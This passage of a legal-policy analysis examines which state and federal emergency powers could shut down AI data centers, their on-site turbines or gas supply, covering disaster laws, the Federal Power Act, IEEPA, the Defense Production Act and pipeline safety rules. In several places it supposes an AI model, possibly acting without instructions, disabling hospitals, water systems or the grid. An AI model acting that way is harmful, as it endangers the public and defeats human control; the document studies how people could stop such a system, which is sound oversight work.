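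The word "commandeer" suggests taking something the state needs for its response, such as trucks or portable generators. A governor could argue that it also covers taking control of a power plant to turn it off. Another provision lets the governor control the occupancy of premises in a disaster area, so the governor could at least order the staff to leave.

Virginia's law fits a shutdown order better. Section 44-146.17 of the state code lets the governor "control, restrict, allocate or regulate the use, sale, production and distribution" of fuel and other resources. A governor could restrict how much gas a plant burned without taking over the plant. Such a restriction would be easiest to defend during a fuel shortage, when the gas could heat homes instead.

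A governor can sign either kind of order within hours, and neither provision requires the property to have a grid connection. Getting the owner to obey may take longer. In Texas, the disaster law's usual criminal penalty for disobeying an emergency order is a fine of up to $1,000 or up to 180 days in jail. The fine is too small to deter a large AI company, but the threat of jail might persuade its managers to comply. If they still refused, the governor would need a court order, or state officers who could enter the site and safely shut the plant down.

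### When the danger is an AI system

No governor appears to have tried to use these powers because of what an AI system was doing, and no court appears to have ruled on whether a governor could.

A governor could reasonably argue that the Texas statute's definition of a disaster covers an AI system that was disabling hospitals or water systems. The statute defines a disaster as the occurrence or imminent threat of widespread or severe damage, injury or loss of life from any natural or man-made cause, including a "cybersecurity event" or any "other public calamity requiring emergency action." The property that a governor commandeers does not have to be damaged or polluting, as long as taking it is necessary to deal with the disaster.

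Virginia's definition of an emergency is also broad. It covers man-made events that may cause substantial harm to people or property and may call for action beyond what existing law contemplates. Colorado's governor declared an emergency over a cyberattack in 2018, and Louisiana's did so in 2019. Both governors used their declarations to get help to the victims, but neither took over a private company's computers.

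The owner could answer that legislatures wrote these laws for physical disasters and shortages, and that courts should read their general phrases accordingly. The power to commandeer property would then let a state obtain supplies for a disaster response, but not let the governor regulate AI. Virginia's power over fuel would likewise be for managing scarce resources. The owner could also argue that the shutdown was unnecessary, because the company could stop the model itself or because copies were running in other states.

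Court decisions from the Covid-19 pandemic support both sides. In *Friends of Danny DeVito v. Wolf* (2020), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld the governor's closure of businesses under a disaster law that did not mention pandemics. It rejected the argument that the law's general words covered only events similar to those it listed. Later that year, Michigan's Supreme Court struck down one of the laws its governor had relied on, because it gave the governor too much legislative power.

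A governor would probably have the better case while an attack was under way and good evidence traced it to a particular data center. A judge would be reluctant to order the power restored in the first few days. The governor's case would be much weaker if the order were based on a model's alarming performance in a laboratory test, since the state would have to show an imminent threat of widespread or severe damage. It would also weaken with each renewal of the emergency, because the legislature would have had more time to pass a law about AI without doing so.

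## Federal emergency powers over power plants and industry

A governor's disaster powers apply only within the state, and a governor may not want to use them against a company that has invested billions of dollars there. The federal government also has emergency powers over electricity, industrial production, foreign-owned property and communications. Congress wrote most of them to maintain supplies during a war or shortage, so they are better suited to forcing a power plant to run than to shutting it down.

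### Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act

The Energy Secretary holds the main federal emergency power over electricity. Section 202(c) lets the Secretary require "temporary connections of facilities" and "such generation, delivery, interchange, or transmission of electric energy" as the Secretary judges will best meet an emergency and serve the public interest. The Secretary can use this power during a war or in an emergency caused by a sudden rise in demand, by a shortage of electricity, power plants, lines or fuel, or by "other causes." The statute lets the Secretary act "with or without notice, hearing, or report," so an order can take effect the day someone asks for it.

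From 2000 through October 1, 2026, the Energy Department used this power in response to 39 events, 23 of them severe weather such as storms or heat waves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026). Until 2025, the orders either required particular generators to run or temporarily connected the Texas grid to neighboring grids. Since then, the department has also used them to keep old power plants from retiring and to make Puerto Rico's utility clear vegetation around transmission lines. None of the published orders required a generator to reduce its output or shut down, a use that the Congressional Research Service describes as untested.

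The D.C. Circuit issued the first court ruling on any of the orders blocking plant retirements in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, had planned to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant in May 2025, and state regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the plan. Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered the plant to stay available. In September 2026 the court held that Wright had exceeded his authority under section 202(c) because the mere possibility of a shortfall does not justify an order. As the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy* summarizes the ruling, the section covers a risk of substantial harm from inadequate electricity supply that requires immediate action by the Department of Energy rather than the states.

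The ruling came almost 16 months after the first Campbell order, which had lasted only three months before the department renewed it. In October the department asked the court to reconsider, and 13 states supported the request. On November 13 it issued another order for the same plant, which runs to February 12, 2027. A company that objects to an emergency order therefore can't count on the courts for quick relief.

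### Ordering a generator to stop

The statute lets the Secretary "require" generation, and no court appears to have decided whether that includes a power to forbid it. One argument for such a power is that the Secretary chooses how much generation will best meet the emergency, so an order to run a plant at 50 megawatts also forbids running it at 100. Too much electricity can endanger a network as well as too little, and grid operators routinely tell generators to reduce their output when the lines can't carry any more. The Congressional Research Service describes the power as covering almost any temporary change to how the electricity system operates. The Puerto Rico orders also suggest that the department reads the statute loosely, since they covered cutting back shrubs, which is not itself generation or transmission.

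The argument against shutdown authority starts with ordinary English, in which requiring someone to generate electricity is the opposite of forbidding it. A judge would probably look for clearer wording in the statute, because the Federal Power Act generally denies federal regulators authority over generating plants. The Campbell ruling strengthens the narrow reading. If the emergency must be a shortage of electricity, closing a power plant would normally make it worse.

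Courts would probably uphold an order to reduce the output of a grid-connected plant that was overloading the network, but probably not an order to stop a plant because of its exhaust or the behavior of an AI model it powered.

During a real shortage, the Secretary could stop most of a data center's computing without prohibiting it, by ordering the data center's power plant to supply the grid. If the 1,000-megawatt data center described earlier, which has 1,200 megawatts of its own generation, could export 1,000 megawatts through its grid connection, the Secretary could order it to deliver that much. The turbines would keep running, but only 200 megawatts would be left for the computers. The word "delivery" seems to cover such an order directly, and the order would respond to a supply problem, as the D.C. Circuit requires.

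### Islanded plants

A fully islanded plant has no line to deliver power to anyone else. The Secretary can require a temporary connection, but building one would usually take longer than the emergency. Such an order is more realistic for a site that has a working utility connection and has only opened its breaker.

The Energy Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations apply section 202(c) to any "entity" that owns or operates generation, with no exemption for plants that are off the grid. But they define "entity" to include "a private or public corporation (utility)," so the owner of an off-grid plant could argue that the rules don't cover it because it is not a utility. The department would answer that it has issued orders in Texas for years, even though most of FERC's powers don't apply to the grid there.

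The order's purpose is a bigger obstacle than the definition, because shutting down an islanded plant frees gas but no electricity. The statute lists a fuel shortage as a possible emergency, but the government would more naturally respond to one with an order about the gas.

### The 2026 orders on backup generators

In January 2026 Wright began applying section 202(c) to equipment inside data centers. He wrote to grid operators on January 22, as Winter Storm Fern approached, and offered them a draft order on backup power. The draft covered standby generators, batteries and other on-site sources at data centers and major industrial or commercial sites, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Prepares to Unleash Backup Generation Ahead of Winter Storm Fern* (2026).

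ERCOT asked for an order two days later and got it the same evening. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* authorized ERCOT to direct these customers to run their generators as a last resort before an Energy Emergency Alert 3, or during one. Level 3 is the highest of three alert levels, at which a grid operator may resort to load shedding. The order exempted generators at hospitals, defense sites, water plants and other critical facilities. The department's *Order No. 202-26-06*, for PJM, and *Order No. 202-26-07*, for the utility Duke Energy in the Carolinas, had much the same terms.

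| Grid operator or utility | Who could direct the data centers | In force in 2026 | Whether anyone used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | ERCOT, by email | January 24–27 | Unclear |
| PJM | PJM, with transmission companies | January 26–31 | Unclear |
| Duke Energy | Duke | January 26 to February 3, with an extension | Unclear |
| PJM | PJM, with transmission companies and local utilities | June 30 to July 7, with an extension | Warning on July 2, but no instruction to switch |

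The Texas order depended heavily on customers' cooperation. Under ERCOT's *Notice of U.S. Department of Energy Section 202(c) Order Affecting Certain Customers* (2026), ERCOT would email each data center the department had identified, which would then have to switch promptly to its own generators. Other customers with at least one megawatt of backup could volunteer to be bound. ERCOT did not intend local utilities to act if a customer ignored the email, though the customer could still lose grid power in ordinary load shedding.

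PJM (2026) applied for firmer authority in May, asking the department to let utilities disconnect data centers from the grid so that they would switch automatically to backup power. Bryson (2026) proposed this again in June, before a heat wave, in *Request for Emergency Order Under Federal Power Act, Section 202(c)*. The request covered sites with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts, and under its new emergency procedures PJM aimed to have these sites running on their own generators within 15 minutes. The department authorized PJM to call on transmission companies and local utilities "as needed" to carry out the resulting order.

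Demand in PJM reached a record 168,158 megawatts on July 2, while unusually many power plants were out of service. Hanson (2026), in *July 2026 heat dome events highlight environmental, situational awareness risk factors*, reports that PJM warned large customers around Baltimore, Washington and northern Virginia that they might have to switch to backup generation. PJM never gave the instruction, so the diesels that ran at Digital Realty's Ashburn site in early July were apparently not running on a federal directive. According to the Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), which extended the June order, conditions on the evening of July 2 "nearly compelled" PJM to use the backup power.

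The clearest reported use was in Florida, where three utilities had similar orders. About 300 megawatts of backup generation ran there on February 2, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Prevented Blackouts & Saved American Lives During Winter Storms* (2026). Hundreds of the generators were at Publix grocery stores. The Congressional Research Service says it is unclear how much backup generation has run under these orders in total.

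The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists further orders with the same provision for the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central states, in July and August, for Duke in September and for PJM as late as October. All of them require generators to run. The closest any comes to ordering a shutdown is allowing PJM to have utilities cut a data center's grid supply, which is meant to start the data center's own generators.

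The orders show how far the department thinks its authority extends. They cover backup generators "whether synchronized or not to the bulk power system," which includes machines that never send power to the grid. But running these machines relieves the shortage because the customers who own them would otherwise use grid electricity. That reasoning doesn't apply to a campus with no grid connection.

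### Overriding a pollution shutdown

A section 202(c) order can also keep a plant running after environmental regulators want it shut down. Since 2015, the statute has provided that an action necessary to comply with an order does not violate any federal, state or local environmental law. The company is protected from penalties and citizen suits over that action, even if a court later overturns the order.

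Power plants rely on this protection regularly. During the early July heat wave, a companion order let PJM run specified plants regardless of their permit limits, and PJM estimated that this supplied about 3.25 gigawatts, according to Hanson. Backup diesel generators are an obvious candidate for the same protection because their air permits often allow few hours of operation. Wright made clear in December 2025 that emissions rules were not his priority, saying, "Emissions rules or whatever … people, come on," as quoted in *Wright uses deep freeze to unleash data center generators* (Wittenberg, 2026).

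Suppose Judge Brown ordered xAI's turbines in Southaven to stop during a heat wave. If the Memphis data center could draw replacement power from the grid, the Secretary could find that the extra demand threatened the region's supply and order the turbines to keep running. While in effect, the Secretary's order would protect xAI from liability under the environmental law that the injunction enforced. A careful company would still ask the judge to suspend the injunction first, because relying on that protection alone would risk contempt of court. The Secretary's order would also protect xAI against an EPA order under section 303, because that section is environmental law too.

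Under the statute, an order that conflicts with environmental law lasts at most 90 days, though the Secretary can renew it. It must require operation only during the hours necessary to meet the emergency, and must minimize environmental harm as far as practicable. The statute's protection from liability covers only environmental laws, not fire codes or other laws. After the Campbell ruling, the department would also need evidence of a specific supply problem, and the military's need for an AI model would not qualify.

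During a war, the statute lets the Secretary issue an order without first finding a shortage. The federal government has already argued that US forces relied on xAI's Grok in the fighting with Iran, and it could try to use that conflict to justify an order. A court would then have to decide whether hostilities without a formal declaration by Congress are a "war" under the 1935 text. Of the power's 29 known uses before 2000, 22 were connected with the Second World War.

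### Grid security emergencies

Congress added section 215A to the Federal Power Act in 2015 to deal with attacks on the grid. The Energy Secretary can use it only after the president declares a grid security emergency in writing. The president can do so over a malicious act that uses electronic communication to disrupt the computers and networks the grid depends on, with significant effects on its reliability. An electromagnetic pulse, a geomagnetic storm or a physical attack can also qualify. The president can declare the emergency when the danger is imminent, before any damage occurs.

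The Secretary can then order whatever emergency measures are necessary to protect or restore the grid. Congress did not list the measures or limit them to generating and delivering electricity, so the Secretary could order equipment to be shut down. Each order lasts up to 15 days. The Secretary can extend it by up to 15 days at a time, but only if the president issues another declaration that the emergency continues or the measure is still needed. No president appears to have declared a grid security emergency.

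A cyberattack by people using an AI model would fit this definition well. An attack that a model carried out without anyone's instructions less clearly fits, because the model's developer could argue that an accident is not a "malicious act." Judges would probably hesitate to accept that argument during a blackout, but the text allows it.

The Secretary can give these orders only to the bodies that oversee grid reliability and to the owners, users and operators of critical electric infrastructure, most of which is by definition part of the bulk power system. A data center that buys grid power is arguably a user of that infrastructure, so the Secretary could order it to stop an attack on the grid launched from its site or shut down. An islanded campus uses none of that infrastructure, so the Secretary could not use section 215A to turn it off. If an attack came from the campus, the Secretary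 could still order utilities to disconnect their vulnerable control systems from the internet.

One category in the statute does not depend on the bulk power system. It covers electric infrastructure that serves a facility the Secretary has designated as critical to national defense, if a separate company owns the infrastructure. An off-grid plant could qualify if it supplied a designated data center. But the category is meant to keep power flowing to the facility, so it supports orders to protect the plant's turbines rather than shut them down.

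A company that obeys a section 215A order has broad legal protection. Steps necessary to comply do not violate the Federal Power Act or its reliability standards. Section 215A also treats compliance like compliance with a section 202(c) order, so section 202(c)'s protection from environmental liability applies as well.

### The Defense Production Act

The president also has emergency powers unrelated to the grid. One comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president steer private industry toward national defense. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024), by the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, examines how the government might use such laws on advanced AI.

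The president can require a company to fill defense orders before its other orders, and can allocate materials, services and facilities as necessary to promote the national defense, which Congress has defined to include energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The president does not have to declare a national emergency first, and these powers apply whether or not a plant is on the grid.

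The federal government could stop a generator by using its allocation power under the Defense Production Act. Under the Energy Department's rules, a "directive" can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or to divert facilities from one purpose to another. If a military base were short of gas or generating equipment, the government could plausibly take a data center's share. The allocation power can also support prohibitions. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in April 2020 to restrict exports of masks and other medical supplies.

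The Act provides much weaker support for an order that only turns the computers off. Allocation means deciding who gets a scarce resource, and a president who shut down a dangerous AI system would not be giving its electricity or chips to anyone. Government lawyers could argue that stopping an attack on hospitals or water systems protects critical infrastructure, which Congress counts as national defense, but they would still have to explain how the order allocated something.

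A 2023 order by President Biden used a different part of the Act, the power to gather information from industry, to require reports from developers training the largest AI models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Requiring information from companies is a far milder step than closing them, so the order gives little support to a shutdown.

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it every few years. The 2018 renewal ran only to September 30, 2025, so an order issued now would depend on a later extension. A willful violation ordinarily carries a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is small for an AI company, so the threat of prison would matter more, as it would with a governor's emergency order.

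### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for most US economic sanctions, gives the president a much more direct power to prohibit. The president can forbid the use of any property within US jurisdiction, such as a gas turbine, a building or a rack of servers, if a foreign country or foreign national has any interest in it. A willful violation can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison.

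The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. The president can issue the declaration and the prohibition on the same day. Congress can end the emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution.

The foreign interest in the property may be easy to find, because the government reads the term broadly and many data center projects have foreign investors, lenders or tenants. The Japanese company SoftBank, for example, is one of OpenAI's partners in Stargate.

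Showing that the threat comes from abroad is harder. If hackers overseas had taken control of a model in Texas, or a hostile government were renting computers there for an attack, a prohibition would fit the Act. In 2015 President Obama declared a national emergency over cyberattacks from abroad, and later presidents have renewed it, so a new declaration might not be necessary. If an American company lost control of its own model in the United States, the president would have to point to some substantial foreign cause, and a fear that foreign rivals might copy the model would be a weak one.

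In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court held that the Act's power to "regulate" imports does not let the president impose tariffs. An order against using a power plant would be easier to defend, because the Act expressly lets the president "prohibit" the use of property. Still, the decision suggests that the justices will not read a major new power into general language just because the president has declared an emergency.

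The Act also excludes personal communications and most trade in information. In 2020 federal judges relied on those exclusions to block the Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app. An AI company could argue that its model's answers are information too. That argument would be reasonable against a chatbot ban, but much weaker if the government could show that the computers were breaking into other people's systems.

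### Section 706 of the Communications Act

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close communications facilities or have the government take them over, with separate rules for radio and wire. The Institute for Law and AI thought a president could conceivably use the section against data centers.

The radio provision is easier to trigger. The president only has to proclaim a war, a threat of war, a public peril or disaster, or another national emergency, and find that the step is necessary for national security or defense. The provision covers radio stations and devices that emit electromagnetic radiation, as almost any computer does. But Congress limited the power to close devices to those "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles," so a server would not qualify. It added that language in the 1950s, when it feared that enemy bombers could find their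 targets by following radio signals.

The wire provision comes closer to covering data centers. It lets the president close "any facility or station for wire communication," and the Act defines wire communication to include the equipment and services that go with sending signals by cable. A data center receives requests and sends answers over fiber-optic cables, so government lawyers could argue that it is such a facility. The owner would reply that the cables carry the communications and the data center only computes, so it is no more a wire communication facility than an office full of telephones is a telephone exchange. The owner's reading seems more natural. The president must also proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States, so an accident with a domestic AI system would not be enough.

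Closing the cables that serve the site would be legally safer than closing the building. An islanded campus still needs them to receive data and reach its users. If it had a satellite link, the president could probably close that under the radio provision. The turbines and computers would keep running and training could continue, but the AI system would be much less able to harm anyone outside.

No president appears to have used section 706 against a data center or any part of the internet. A first attempt would raise free speech objections, especially if the targeted site or cables also served millions of people unconnected to the danger.

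### A president without a statute

If none of these laws applied, a president might still order a shutdown and claim authority from the Constitution alone. The leading case on such claims is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons. On April 8, he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills, though no statute authorized the seizure. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three.

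Courts today mostly follow Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in the case. Jackson wrote that presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. If Congress has said nothing, the outcome is uncertain and depends heavily on the circumstances. Jackson thought Truman's seizure conflicted with the will of Congress because Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes and, five years earlier, had considered and rejected a general power to seize factories.

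A data center's owner could make a similar argument. Congress has let EPA act against dangerous pollution, the Energy Secretary against shortages and attacks on the grid, and the president against foreign threats. It attached conditions to each power, and a president who ignored them would be doing roughly what Truman did. The government's best answer is that Congress does not appear to have considered and rejected a power to stop a dangerous AI system, so its silence might leave the president some room to act.

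The danger would probably matter most. Courts have long accepted that a president can respond to a sudden attack on the country without waiting for Congress. If computers in one building were disabling hospitals and power lines across several states, ordering the building's power shut off would look like that kind of response. An alarming test result would be a much weaker basis for a president's order, as it would be for a governor's order.

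The Supreme Court decided the steel case eight weeks after the seizure, which was fast for a dispute of that size. A district judge ruled against Truman after three weeks, but an appeals court let the government keep the mills until the Supreme Court decided. Eight weeks is long enough for a shutdown to stop an attack, so an order could achieve its purpose even if courts later found it unlawful.

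## Cutting off the gas supply

A gas-fired campus that has left the electric grid still depends on a pipeline, usually owned by another company. That company can shut off the gas by closing a valve. But gas law, like electricity law, mostly protects customers from losing their supply. Most of the government's powers over gas apply only during a shortage or when the pipeline itself is dangerous.

### Four routes to the turbines

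Gas can reach an on-site plant in four ways, and the regulators differ for each.

| Route | Who regulates the service | Who regulates safety |
|---|---|---|
| Interstate pipeline | FERC | Mainly the federal Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration |
| Intrastate pipeline | A state commission | Usually the state, under federal minimum standards |
| Local gas utility | A state commission, or the city if it owns the utility | Usually the state, under federal minimum standards |
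| Private line from a gas field | Often nobody | The state regulates the wells; rules for the line depend on its type and location |

In Texas, the state gas commission is the Railroad Commission, which also regulates oil and gas wells but no longer regulates railroads. A large campus often needs its own branch line, called a lateral, from a major pipeline because the local utility's mains are too small.

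A lateral, like a power plant, is easiest to stop before it is built. A company needs FERC's approval to build one from an interstate pipeline, but "blanket" certificates let pipeline companies build many smaller projects without a separate case. FERC has proposed extending these certificates to more types of project and raising their cost limits, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Wayne Christian Praises Proposal to Streamline Federal Natural Gas Permitting*. If FERC adopts the proposal, opponents will have fewer chances to object.

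### How long a plant could run without its pipeline

A 500-megawatt simple-cycle plant on a data center campus, burning 9,500 Btu of gas per kilowatt-hour, would use 114 billion Btu a day at full output. That is about 110 million cubic feet of gas, roughly what 600,000 American homes use on an average day.

If the pipeline company closed the valve, the plant could keep running only on stored or delivered fuel. These are rough estimates of how long different amounts would last at full output:

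| Fuel on site | Running time |
|---|---|
| Gas left in a ten-mile, 24-inch lateral | Under an hour |
| 1 million gallons of liquefied natural gas (LNG) | 18 hours |
| 1 million gallons of diesel | 29 hours |
| 5 million gallons of diesel | 6 days |
| A utility-size LNG tank holding the equivalent of 1 billion cubic feet | 9 days |

The turbines can burn diesel only if they are dual-fuel. Replacing the gas entirely would take about 830,000 gallons of diesel a day, or a tanker truck every 14 minutes. A campus could manage that for a few days, but probably not for a month, especially if its neighbors needed fuel too.

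Data centers also commonly keep a day or two of fuel for their separate emergency diesel generators. The owner could make the fuel last longer by pausing AI training and running only the most valuable computers. Closing the gas valve is therefore a poor way to stop a cyberattack already under way, unless someone also stops the diesel generators. It would work much better against an owner who planned to defy a shutdown order for weeks.

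### Who loses gas first in a shortage

Pipeline companies sell firm service, which reserves capacity for the customer, and interruptible service, which is cheaper but lets the company stop deliveries when firm customers need the capacity. Grid planners worry about power plants that lack firm service, and a report for the Natural Gas Council, an industry group, called for better coordination between the gas and electric industries (Wilden (2026), in *Electric sector needs firm gas supply to protect grid reliability*). A data center that can't draw backup power from the grid has an even stronger reason to pay for firm service.

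Firm customers can still lose gas if the pipeline company can't serve them all. This is called gas curtailment. In Texas, the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Curtailment Standards*, in force since September 2022, rank firm customers in this order:

1. homes, hospitals, water plants and other "human needs" customers, and the local utilities that serve them;
2. power plants registered with the grid operator;
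3. industrial and commercial sites, for the minimum gas they need to prevent injury or serious damage;
4. businesses that use less than 3 million cubic feet a day;
5. large users that have no alternative fuel;
6. large users that could burn something else;
7. everyone else.

The gas utility or pipeline company first interrupts customers without firm service, then cuts service from the bottom of the list. It can propose its own plan to the commission, but the list's top three places have to stay the same.

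Leaving the grid makes a plant's gas supply easier to cut off under this rule. A plant registered with ERCOT ranks second in priority for gas, regardless of who uses its electricity. An islanded plant generally falls outside ERCOT's connection process. If it isn't registered, it would probably rank fifth, or sixth if its turbines could burn diesel. A developer who installs dual-fuel turbines to protect against a pipeline failure could therefore lose gas sooner.

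Customers of the same rank share cuts in proportion to the gas they have scheduled, so a low-ranked plant may be able to keep running at reduced output. If a pipeline could deliver only 70% of the gas scheduled by fifth-ranked customers, the 500-megawatt plant's output would fall to about 350 megawatts.

The rule also has two large gaps. It covers only intrastate service, so it does not apply to a Texas campus that takes gas directly from an interstate pipeline. It also exempts gas sales by companies that are not gas utilities, although it covers gas that a utility merely transports for someone else.

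FERC-approved tariffs set the rules for curtailment on interstate pipelines. In *FPC v. Louisiana Power & Light* (1972), the Supreme Court held that FERC's predecessor could regulate curtailment even of gas that a pipeline company sold directly to an industrial user or power plant. Under today's tariffs, pipelines commonly reduce firm deliveries proportionally when capacity runs short, regardless of how customers use the gas. An AI campus with a firm contract may therefore lose no larger a share of its deliveries than a city does.

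### Texas in February 2021

Texas wrote its current list of gas supply priorities after Winter Storm Uri. The previous list had no separate place for power plants. On February 12, 2021, the day the governor declared a disaster, the Railroad Commission of Texas met and changed that list. Its *Emergency Order* (2021) kept homes and other human needs customers first and put the power plants that served them in second place. It also required gas utilities with their own approved plans to adopt the same top two priorities.

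The commission first set the order to expire on February 19, then extended it to February 23, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Notice to Operators* (2021). The governor separately required gas producers to offer their gas to power plants in Texas before selling it out of state. Oklahoma regulators approved an order on February 16 that let suppliers reduce gas to certain large customers, according to the Oklahoma Corporation Commission's *Commission approves emergency order on natural gas supply* (2021).

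The Texas order shows that a state can change gas priorities within a day. The Railroad Commission of Texas credits the order with helping 99.95% of gas utilities' residential customers keep their service. If the commission used the same wording again, a plant that powered only a data center would not qualify for second priority, even if it were registered with ERCOT, because it would not serve human needs customers.

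Neither the 2021 order nor the permanent rule lets the commission single out a customer because of its pollution or its AI models. If a regulator put one data center at the bottom of the priority list, it would have to explain how that protected other customers' gas. The pipeline company would have to resume deliveries once supplies recovered.

### Ending service when there is enough gas

If a governor asked an interstate pipeline company to cut off gas to a campus because an AI model there was dangerous, section 7(b) of the Natural Gas Act, 15 U.S.C. 717f, would require the company to get FERC's permission before abandoning the service. FERC must first hold a hearing and find either that the gas supply is too depleted to justify continuing service or that the "public convenience or necessity" permits the company to stop. FERC could perhaps interpret that phrase to cover a public danger,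 but a contested case would probably take months.

FERC's approval matters less when a contract expires, because the commission has already authorized many modern transportation services to end at that point. But a customer with a long-term firm contract can often keep its capacity by matching the best competing offer, so waiting for the contract to expire may not cut off the gas either.

A temporary interruption does not need the same approval. Tariffs let pipeline companies reduce deliveries for repairs and for events beyond their control, which contracts call *force majeure*. A binding government order might count as such an event and protect the company from damages claims. As with an electric utility, a governor's request alone would not be enough.

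Intrastate pipelines and local utilities generally do not need FERC's permission to stop serving a customer, so a state has more freedom to order them to cut off gas. The state still needs legal authority for the order, such as the Virginia governor's emergency power over fuel, and it may face a claim under the customer's contract.

### Presidential gas emergencies

The president has three emergency powers over gas, all from laws that President Carter signed on November 9, 1978. Shortages had closed schools and factories in previous winters, and many officials thought the country was running out of gas. Congress also banned gas and oil as the main fuel for new power plants, with exceptions. It lifted most of that ban in 1987, but the emergency powers are still in the U.S. Code.

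| Power | Required emergency | What the president can do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 U.S.C. 3361–3363 | Severe gas shortage, national or regional | Direct gas to high-priority users | 120 days, renewable |
| 15 U.S.C. 717z | Severe gas shortage, national or regional | Forbid large plants that can burn oil to burn gas | 120 days, renewable |
| 42 U.S.C. 8374 | National energy shortage with one of several listed causes | Forbid large plants to use gas, oil or both as their main fuel | 90 days, with congressional review of extensions |

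The Natural Gas Policy Act lets the government redirect gas in an emergency. To declare one under the U.S. Code's *Declaration of emergency* section, the president must find that a severe shortage exists or is imminent and that it endangers the supply for high-priority uses, mainly homes and small businesses. The president must also have exhausted alternatives as far as practicable. A 1980 executive order then lets the Energy Secretary exercise the remaining powers.

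The government can let pipeline companies and local utilities buy emergency supplies, and can require pipelines to carry the gas if they have room. It can also allocate gas to meet high-priority needs, much as it can allocate materials under the Defense Production Act. If it allocated a campus's gas to a city, the campus's turbines would stop unless they had another fuel. No president appears to have declared an emergency under the act that grants these gas powers, so nobody has tested how quickly the government could work out whose gas to take.

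### Forbidding a plant to burn gas

Section 717z of Title 15 of the U.S. Code lets the president order a plant to stop burning gas, but only if the plant can burn oil instead. The switch must not damage the equipment or interfere with operations, and oil must be available for as long as the order lasts. The gas saved must also be able to reach a high-priority user served by an interstate pipeline before the emergency ends.

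These conditions make section 717z nearly useless for shutting down a data center. The president cannot use it against a gas-only turbine, and a dual-fuel turbine can keep supplying electricity on oil. The 500-megawatt plant would burn about 100 million gallons of diesel during a 120-day order, so the president might also struggle to show that enough was available.

An order under this section would be hard to block. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can suspend one before a final judgment, and only after an opportunity for a hearing. But the president must exempt a plant to the extent necessary to relieve an air pollution emergency of the kind covered by section 303 of the Clean Air Act. If dozens of plants switched to oil during stagnant weather, some might have to go back to gas.

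Section 8374 of Title 42, part of the *Powerplant and Industrial Fuel Use Act of 1978*, is much stronger because it lets the president forbid a plant to burn either gas or oil, even if it has no other fuel. An order against both could stop the turbines and keep the owner from switching them to diesel.

The president can use this authority only after declaring a "severe energy supply interruption," which the U.S. Code defines as a national shortage that is an emergency of significant scope and duration. The shortage must also threaten major harm to national safety or the economy, and result from an interruption in petroleum supplies, sabotage, terrorism or an act of God. A regional cold spell would not qualify, nor would a shortage caused only by rising demand at data centers.

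The president must issue the order personally, because the act forbids delegating that decision. The president must also publish the order and report to Congress within five days of issuing it. To extend the order, the president must send Congress a new one for review.

If an AI system crippled refineries or pipelines across the country, the president might be able to use section 8374, because the attack could count as sabotage. Section 8374 does not require the government to show that another customer could use the fuel saved by an order, so an order against the campus behind the attack would fit the text better than one under section 717z. A court might still object if the order did nothing to relieve the resulting energy shortage. If the AI system attacked banks or hospitals without causing an energy shortage, section 8374 would not apply.

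### Plants that sell no electricity

Both powers to forbid burning gas cover an "electric powerplant" or a "major fuel-burning installation," with the same definitions. An electric powerplant must produce electricity for sale or exchange, so a plant whose turbines a company runs only to power its own computers is not an electric powerplant under the 1978 act.

It is probably still a major fuel-burning installation, which can be a boiler, a gas turbine, a combined-cycle unit or an internal combustion engine. The definition doesn't require the installation to sell electricity. It covers a single unit that can burn at least 100 million Btu an hour, enough for about 10.5 megawatts in the earlier example, or two or more units on one site that can together burn at least 250 million Btu an hour. The 500-megawatt plant burns 19 times the threshold for multiple units.

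A developer therefore can't avoid these powers by putting the turbines and the computers in one company or by splitting them between two. Congress removed installations from several other parts of the act in 1987 but left them in the emergency section.

It is less certain that this authority covers plants made up of small engines. Stargate Frontier's 620 engines average about 4.2 megawatts, so each is well under the 100-million-Btu threshold for a single unit. Together they far exceed the threshold for a site, but the act lets the Energy Secretary issue a rule excluding units that small from the total. A government lawyer would have to check the department's rules before relying on this authority against an engine plant.

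The definitions also require the equipment to be "stationary." An owner of trailer-mounted turbines might repeat xAI's argument that such turbines are mobile, though Judge Brown has rejected that argument under Mississippi's air plan. Neither definition includes fuel cells, so a campus that ran entirely on them would probably be beyond both powers.

### Dangerous pipelines

Pipeline safety law allows regulators to stop gas deliveries even when gas is plentiful. The Secretary of Transportation holds the federal powers, and the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration uses them on the Secretary's behalf. Its orders bind the pipeline's operator, so the gas can be cut off without the data center owner's cooperation.

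Under *Pipeline facilities hazardous to life and property* (49 U.S.C. 60112), the agency can issue a corrective action order only if it finds that a pipeline facility is or would be hazardous to life, property or the environment. It considers factors such as the pipe's age, its pressure and how many people live nearby. The order can require repairs or testing, or restrict or suspend use of the line. The operator normally gets notice and a chance for a hearing first. If waiting would probably cause serious harm, the agency can issue the order immediately and offer a hearing as soon as practicable afterward.

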